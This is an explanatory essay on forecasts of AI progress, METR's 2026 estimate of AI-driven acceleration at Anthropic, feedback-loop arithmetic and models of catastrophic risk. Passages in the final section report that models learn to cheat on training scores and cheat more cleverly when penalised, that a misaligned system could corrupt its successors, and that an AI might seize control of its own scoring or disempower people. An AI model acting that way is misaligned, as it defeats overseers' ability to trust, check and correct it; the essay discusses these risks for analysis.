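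Their preferred input became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If the uplift is u, the simple version of the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 in August 2026, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes u − 1 about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

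Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but harder to measure. Kokotajlo's figure drew partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who the authors thought probably overestimate it. His rough lower bound of 1.04 came from a METR study that METR considered biased downwards. If the model starts from 1.04 and the other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030, two years later than with Kokotajlo's figure.

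Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. But he had chosen the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, with one exception for Lifland, and acknowledged that they might still have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views.

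Two less visible changes in August affect comparisons with other dates. The model began to include the time needed to retrain a system before a software improvement takes effect, which is part of Ord's generation time, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. The forecasters also agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for other slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

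### How the story compared with events

The AI Futures Project also graded its own story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, while its valuation was below the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation run that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph that the group had shared.

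The model therefore did well on time horizons in its first year, but readers who saw only the graph got a forecast that was too fast. The authors also chose the comparison run with hindsight, after titotal had exposed the mistake in the graph. But the run came from the original model, so they did not adjust it to fit the new data.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that events overall were moving at about 65% of the story's speed, which it translates into a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In August 2026 the forecasters dropped some old predictions from the list and raised their estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In April, 65% had given 2028, so a change of ten percentage points in a loosely defined average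 moved the milestone by at least half a year.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are poor measures of what AI can do in practice. Uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, by the authors' own estimate. One of the authors answered that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction, and revenue does depend on customers finding the systems useful. The uplift score was low partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began, according to the August grading. But some of the scenario's events had clearly not happened, such as a Chinese government takeover of the country's leading AI projects.

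### The forecast of November 2026

The group revised its dates again on 10 November 2026, less than three months after the August forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. They converted this to a speedup of 1.7 from AI alone, which put progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

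Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because more productive employees don't add computing power for experiments. Even with the settings of Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The authors all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the post urges the industry to slow down. The authors wanted to publish quickly and warned that errors might remain, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

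They reached the date for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
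| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

At least three of these methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. The self-reported uplift could be too high. Most of the dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several methods use Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

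The February 2027 date warrants particular caution. The authors kept their existing model and discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's figure, which was more than 96% of them under Kokotajlo's settings. The remaining runs come from the tail of a model that had just made a large error, and they are unusual in other ways. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year is slower than in most of the runs that survived the first filter.

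The authors had to weigh METR's estimate against their own model. The August model gave a speedup of 1.7 a 4% chance. If that was right, the new evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speedup as without it to make the odds even. METR's estimate is not that precise, since METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The authors sided with METR and looked for the fault in their own model. They considered changes to its parameters and structure but could not reach strong conclusions. They then used the model to help produce the new dates without having identified the fault.

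### Responsiveness and instability

Frequent changes are compatible with honest forecasting, because an honest forecaster should revise when evidence arrives and should not know in advance in which direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later twice in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. It published its reasons each time, and in April and November 2026 most of them were new measurements. Lifland had also allowed for errors in the April 2025 model by setting his own median more than a year later than its output, and the 2025 revisions went in the direction he expected.

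The December 2025 change is harder to defend as a response to events. METR's time horizon was growing almost exactly as the original model required, yet the forecast moved three to five years later because the model's equations had changed. The correction was reasonable, but it shows that the first dates depended heavily on a formula nobody had checked against past data.

The December 2025 and November 2026 revisions also concern the same quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate that research. In December 2025 the forecasters concluded that they had assumed too large a speedup. In the grading, the speedup was far behind the scenario's prediction. By November 2026 they thought a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario. Some of this change may reflect a real jump in what AI contributes, but it also reflects how badly everyone had measured that contribution.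 The date of each milestone depends on the size of the contribution.

The medians alone make the forecasts look somewhat less stable than they were. Lifland's December range for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and his later medians all fall inside it. But the range also moved. In December he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, and less than a year later he expected the superhuman researcher, a more difficult milestone, to arrive during 2027.

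Forecasts from other models have moved by comparable amounts. Davidson's earlier takeoff model, which estimates the computing power needed for full automation, gave 2040 when he built it. According to the December post, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

Outside observers disagreed about the November forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the forecasters should have updated months sooner, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described their internal pace. If he is right, the November jump was partly a delayed reaction to old evidence, and the dates should have moved gradually earlier over the summer. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

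Naam also discusses the AI 2027 story in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmarks with real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the story had projected, and he finds that the gap is widening every month. He credits the forecasters with many accurate predictions, made before such data existed, but thinks they should now prioritize the data.

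Naam's evidence and METR's come from different companies, and AI that often needs help can still speed up a laboratory. However, the November forecast requires AI to stop needing help within about a year, so OpenAI's figures for unassisted work would have to improve much faster in 2027 than they did between June and October.

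## METR's 2026 measurement of acceleration inside Anthropic

The AI Futures Project revised its dates in November 2026 in response to a study that METR had published five days earlier. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. The estimate that progress had doubled in speed is based largely on test scores, while the attribution to AI is a judgement by METR staff, who saw more evidence than they could publish.

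### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's data went well beyond benchmark scores. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, lines of code, and spending on running AI agents. That last item is a figure that Cunningham and colleagues could not find in public for any company. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis themselves. METR described its supply of information as relatively narrow and disclosed that Anthropic had refused a few requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

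In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR handed over about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing material. In a German copy of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR adds that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

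Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible because the public needs this information to judge where AI is heading.

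METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its speed. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

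Later studies may be easier to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a separate arrangement that gives six METR employees roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public.

### How the index turns test scores into a speed

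The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the public index (ECI) to compare models that took different tests. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores through the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C−D)))

where α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. C has no upper limit, so the index can keep rising after models reach 100% on the easier tests, provided that someone adds harder ones. Like the Elo ratings of chess programs, it is a logarithmic scale.

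The two versions of the index contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of why they diverge. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and more work by AI agents, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He prefers to watch Anthropic's version because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. But AECI would overstate a company's general progress if the company improved faster at coding than at everything else.

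The acceleration factor is the slope of the index after October 2025 divided by the slope before it. In an invented example from Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the factor is 2. Naam uses a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points doubles the 80% time horizon. If the same rule applied to AECI points, time horizons in Thomas's example would have gone from doubling every four months to doubling every two.

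METR estimates the acceleration factor at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's own interpretation that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The interval covers statistical error under one method, and Thomas notes that the result varies more when the method changes. Taking into account evidence it could not publish as well, METR judges the factor to be about 2 relative to March 2024–October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

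### The unreleased models and the slow baseline

Much of the case for a change of slope comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. METR included three of these, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. According to thezvi, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, and later gave about 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the newer models.

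The public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in progress, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old rate. In Thomas's example, the index would gain its usual 15 points in a year plus a one-time 15, for a total of 30, the same as if the slope had doubled. Only models finished after the jump can distinguish the two cases. Thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump. They do make it less likely, but they cover only a few months, and outsiders can't check their scores.

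The factor also depends on the baseline rate of progress. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. Naam similarly attributes much of the visible speed-up to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the factor would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

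However, the baseline period includes the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these models drove the earlier acceleration across the industry, and Anthropic's came early in 2025. Progress was therefore already fast during part of METR's baseline, so the slow-baseline objection holds only if Anthropic lagged behind the industry even then.

### What METR measured, excluded and judged

The report's main claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

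| Claim | Basis | METR's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Measured from test scores | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause this | Excluded, using Anthropic's own records | Confident |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration | Judged from interviews, surveys and internal data | Very uncertain |
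| No major bottleneck will stop further progress in the next 12 months | Judged from internal data | Not confident |

Training compute kept growing throughout, but METR claims that its growth did not speed up, so it can't explain why progress did. Other possible causes include more staff, more computing power for experiments and better data. Naam cites Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't contradict METR, because part of the extra spending pays for the AI agents that do research. It does mean that the acceleration cost money, which matters for whether it can reinforce itself.

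Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 80%, which applies only to October 2026. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew during the year. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and makes few contributions on its own. The 80% figure does not come from an experiment. To measure AI's share directly, Anthropic would have had to run part of its research without AI for long enough to compare.

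METR had not expected this result because its staff reasoned that ideas get harder to find and that progress depends heavily on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would require an extraordinary increase in something else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

A rough calculation shows why they were sceptical. Suppose that half of past progress came from growing training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Suppose also that labour makes up a third of research effort and experiments the rest, with σ = 1 and no duplicated work. Tripling research effort through labour alone would then take 3³ = 27 times as much labour.

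Few people would claim that AI has done that. Either AI also helps Anthropic learn more from each experiment, which would greatly lower the requirement, or other causes matter more than METR thinks, or the index overstates the speed-up. The published evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, though the redacted evidence may well do so.

METR's judgement about bottlenecks is weaker still. It looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and found none that it expected to become a bottleneck within a year. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A limit can also stay hidden until research speeds up enough to reach it.

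### What employees report

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures than the index. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company in proportion. With labour at a third of research effort, as above, even a true twelvefold gain would multiply research effort by only about 2.3. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling of progress, but also with a much smaller change if employees exaggerated.

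Earlier surveys had similar weaknesses. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR notes in *Featured Research* that there are reasons to doubt gains of this size.

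METR's own trials are the main reason to distrust such answers. In the first, published in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The second began in August 2025. METR (2026) brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 others, at $50 an hour. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Comparing the average times with and without AI gives its effect without relying on developers' opinions.

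This design works less well as AI gets more useful. Developers who rely on agents become reluctant to submit tasks they might have to do by hand, and those are often the tasks where AI saves the most time. As a result, these trials, though the most rigorous method, now tend to underestimate the benefit of AI, while surveys probably overestimate it.

Measuring the amount of code avoids both problems but creates another, because AI-written code may not be as good or as concise as earlier code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In the simplest case, with σ = 1 and coding as a third of a researcher's work, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output.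 Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

METR limited its main claim to "well-specified tasks" because AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify. Evidence from ordinary work looks much less impressive. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes their employees' tasks. OpenAI first released monthly figures in September 2026 and updated them in November with a longer series and a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon.

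Naam finds that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, not much longer than the 9 minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's own, lower number because some failures may come from researchers giving AI ambiguous or impossible tasks, or from its tools breaking. He reports that this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

ECI scores imply time horizons on METR's tasks of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their horizons on the real tasks. The AI 2027 scenario overshoots the horizons on the real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

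Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, but a specialist who knows the code, such as an AI company's own researcher, may need as little as a tenth of the time. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or around two doublings. Naam rightly notes that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but this adjustment could still account for most of the difference.

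The nature of the tasks could explain much of the rest. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways, besides automatic scoring, that its tasks differ from real ones: no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

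### Why the index can rise quickly while reliable tasks stay short

The factor of 1.9 is a measure of how fast a score is rising, while 16 minutes is a level at one moment, and an AI system can improve quickly and still be far from reliable. The two figures also come from different companies, and Anthropic has not published task records as detailed as OpenAI's.

AI can save a lot of time even on tasks that it often fails. For example, suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while explaining it to an AI system and checking the result would take 15 minutes. If the AI fails, the researcher then does the whole task by hand. The following averages are based on OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours, from March and October 2026.

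| Success rate | Average time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 15 + 0.77 × 180 = 154 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 46% (October) | 15 + 0.54 × 180 = 112 minutes | 1.6 times |

The researcher works 60% faster even though the success rate is 46%, well below 80%. This result depends heavily on how easy it is to recognise a failure. If checking took an hour, the October speed-up would be less than 1.2. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may be a fair guide to some parts of AI research but not others.

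Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's 80% task length has also grown more slowly than the benchmarks imply. The choice of success rate explains some of this gap, since performance on the longer tasks doubled between March and October. Researchers may also give AI harder work as their tools improve, which would lower the success rate at any given task length. But if neither effect is large enough to explain the gap, AECI overstates how fast AI is getting better at research. METR acknowledges that its result may not apply to broader, less well-specified tasks.

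METR also gives reasons why the acceleration could be larger than it estimated. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Naam's data are evidence against the second point, at least for OpenAI.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size of the factor matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. In September 2026 Anthropic found that it had not reached this threshold. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

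The disagreement can depend on wording. METR's central estimate from the index is 1.9, slightly below a doubling, while its overall judgement is about 2. If only AI's contribution counts, 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a factor of about 1.7, which falls short. "Sustained" is also open to interpretation, because the 1.9 is an average over a single year and several of the most important models are only months old. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurement can't establish whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

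On 5 November McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands in relation to the policy. OpenAI's November update gives success rates on tasks. Converting these into a comparable speedup factor would require knowing how much time each success saves.

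### Why a doubled speed does not show a self-sustaining loop

METR treats whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration as a separate question. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of progress, because it amplifies whatever drives progress from outside the loop.

Let e be the rate of progress that growing staff, computing power and budgets would produce without any help from AI. Suppose that each 1% of progress makes AI research more productive and so leads to a further s% of progress. The total rate g is then

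g = e + sg, and therefore g = e/(1 − s)

The loop sustains itself only if s is at least 1. If s is below 1, progress settles at a steady rate, which the table compares with the rate without feedback.

| Strength of the loop (s) | Long-run speed compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
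| 1 or more | No steady rate; progress keeps accelerating |

A loop at half the necessary strength (s = 0.5) would eventually double the speed of progress. If the outside inputs then stopped growing, progress would slow and fade. Naam's estimate of the loop corresponds to an s of about 0.1 to 0.2, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate corresponds to about 0.6. If AI has raised Anthropic's speed by a factor of 1.7 and that speed has settled, s is about 0.4, which is between the two estimates.

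But nobody knows that it has settled, because the feedback needs several generation times to take full effect. A loop with s above 1 would also pass through a doubled speed, and in its early months it could look the same as a loop that was about to level off. Some growth rates have risen recently, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that s is above 1, although a few months of data could show such a rise by chance.

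The formula also assumes that e has stayed the same. If Anthropic has been spending more and more on running AI agents, part of the acceleration comes from investors' and customers' money, and s is lower than an estimate based on speed alone. METR saw how that spending changed over time, so it could examine this assumption in a way that outsiders cannot.

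## From faster progress to a catastrophic point of no return

A feedback loop above its threshold would make AI research faster and faster, but fast research is not in itself a catastrophe. In dA/dt = kA^p, A can go to infinity without anyone coming to harm, because the equation has no variable for harm. To get a catastrophe from a growth model, a forecaster has to add a hazard rate h, the chance per year of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through the next T years is then

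S(T) = e^(−H), where H is the sum of h over those years

If the annual hazard rate, h, is a constant 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 39%. The growth model gives the level and speed of AI at each date, but the forecaster needs a separate premise for how h depends on them. Ordinary exponential growth makes a catastrophe likely if h is high at the level AI will reach in 2030, whereas even a blow-up causes no catastrophe if h stays at zero.

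### What could make fast progress dangerous

One possible link between faster progress and catastrophe is Ord's claim that a feedback loop would speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Suppose that, at today's speed, capability research would produce a dangerous system in five years and safety research would learn how to control it in four, a year early. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research only five times as fast, the dangerous system arrives after 6 months and the ability to control it after nearly 10. If both go ten times as fast, safety research still finishes first, but only by about five weeks, and parliaments and courts work no faster than before.

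The usual reply is that AI can do the safety research too. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, but hopes that AI systems will find the solution during the explosion (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is probably solvable, but not in time. People would also have to check solutions that they might not understand. METR's factor of 1.9 measures only capability, so it can't show whether safety research or capability research is speeding up more.

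Another fear is that flaws will pass from one generation of AI to the next. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align an AI able to replace their researchers, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Ord adds that a single such system could deliberately corrupt all later ones. Christiano (2026), in the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, traces the flaws to training that rewards high scores. Models learn to cheat to get those scores, and when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

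If each generation of models has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that nobody catches and every successor inherits, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is about 40%. That chance is the same whether the ten generations take ten years or ten months, unless the faster pace leaves less time for checking. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it does, with each faster round leaving less time to verify a model before it helps to build the next.

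A flaw also does not have to lead to a takeover. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists several better outcomes if an AI seizes control of its own scoring. The AI might be satisfied with its reward, it might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice in time. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice. Their good behaviour is some evidence about their successors, but those successors will have far more power and different training.

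Finally, one developer could gain a decisive lead. If research runs ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its rival has a lead worth two and a half years of progress at today's speed. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host, replies that AI is a "multiplayer game". In a debate that Shapira published as *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. Competition is a good reason to doubt that there will be a single winner, but it doesn't support his "literally zero" probability of doom, because several AI systems could disempower people together, and competitors have a reason to skip safety checks.

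Theft could also erase a lead. Christiano worries that China would steal a superintelligence from the company that built it, and that the company would then no longer dare to slow down. A forecaster who adds up the dangers should therefore not count both a decisive lead and a stolen model in the same scenario.

### Jones's calculation of acceptable risk

Charles Jones put growth and extinction into one model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g of 10% a year for as long as society runs it, and that every year of running it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years,

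c = c₀e^(gT)  and  S(T) = e^(−δT)

where c is consumption per person and S the chance of survival. Society then stops the AI and keeps that level of consumption forever. It picks the T that gives the highest expected utility, S(T) × u(c), where u is the wellbeing that people get from consumption and death counts as zero.

Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. Society should therefore stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if δ is 1% a year.

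How soon that happens depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v = 6 + ln(c/c₀). For v to reach 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. If γ = 2, v = 7c/c₀ − 1, and consumption only has to grow by a factor of 11/7, or about 1.57.

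| γ | Years of running AI at δ = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | Years of running AI at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

At δ = 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. The best policy switches to never starting at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. With logarithmic utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

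A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings its benefits. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, and death rates halve |
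|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

A singularity adds little to wellbeing when γ is 2 or 3, because wellbeing then has an upper limit even with infinite consumption. Longer lives add much more, since extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. People who give more weight to the distant future should accept almost no extinction risk for higher consumption alone. But if AI also halves death rates, a risk of over 90% is acceptable in Jones's example with less discounting, which is a good reason to distrust the model when its inputs are extreme.

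These figures don't estimate how dangerous AI is. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and the second table gives the risk that people should tolerate, which could be far above or below the real one. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and, after fixing an error in his code, found that pausing is optimal in some cases.

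In the model, faster growth doesn't by itself increase the total risk either. If the growth rate g and the yearly risk δ both double, g/δ stays the same, and society reaches the same consumption in half the time with the same total risk. Faster growth raises the total risk along the way only if the yearly risk rises by a larger proportion than the growth rate.

### The argument that faster growth is safer

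Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety" (quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*). He developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. They distinguish two kinds of risk (Goff, 2025). A state risk applies every year at a given level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war once the weapons exist. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

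If there are only state risks, going faster reduces the total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. For example, if society takes 100 years to cross a stretch of technology with a risk of 0.5% a year, the total risk is 39%. At double the speed, it takes 50 years and the total risk is 22%. Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety, which means the yearly risk may rise at first and later fall. An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth brings the safer period forward.

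Transition risks can reverse the result. As a simple example, let x be the speed of progress compared with today, A the yearly state risk and B today's yearly transition risk. Suppose that transition risk rises with the square of speed. A stretch that would take D years at today's speed takes D/x years, so the total hazard is

H = (D/x)(A + Bx²) = D(A/x + Bx)

This is lowest at x = √(A/B). If the two risks are equal, today's speed is the safest. If the transition risk is 100 times the state risk, the safest speed is a tenth of today's. As long as A is above zero, the safest speed is never zero. The paper reaches the same conclusion for transition risks that rise more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, and 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes that passage.

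Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a strong argument against assuming that a standstill is safe. But it is little help in deciding how fast AI research should go, because a feedback loop inside AI companies would speed up AI first, while their 2024 result applies to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which safety technology speeds up along with everything else.

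One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, gives two reasons to expect an imbalance. Wei Dai argues that safe general AI is harder to build than unsafe general AI and gets less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from computing power. The commenter also notes that in the original model, extinction looks more likely with faster growth if only the next 100 years are considered. The gain comes later, and people must survive the dangerous period to receive it.

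### The dated warnings of November 2026

After METR's report on Anthropic, some forecasters estimated when humanity might lose control of its future. Lifland, as quoted by thezvi, felt "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of our future" and gave a window of "3-12 months", which means between February and November 2027.

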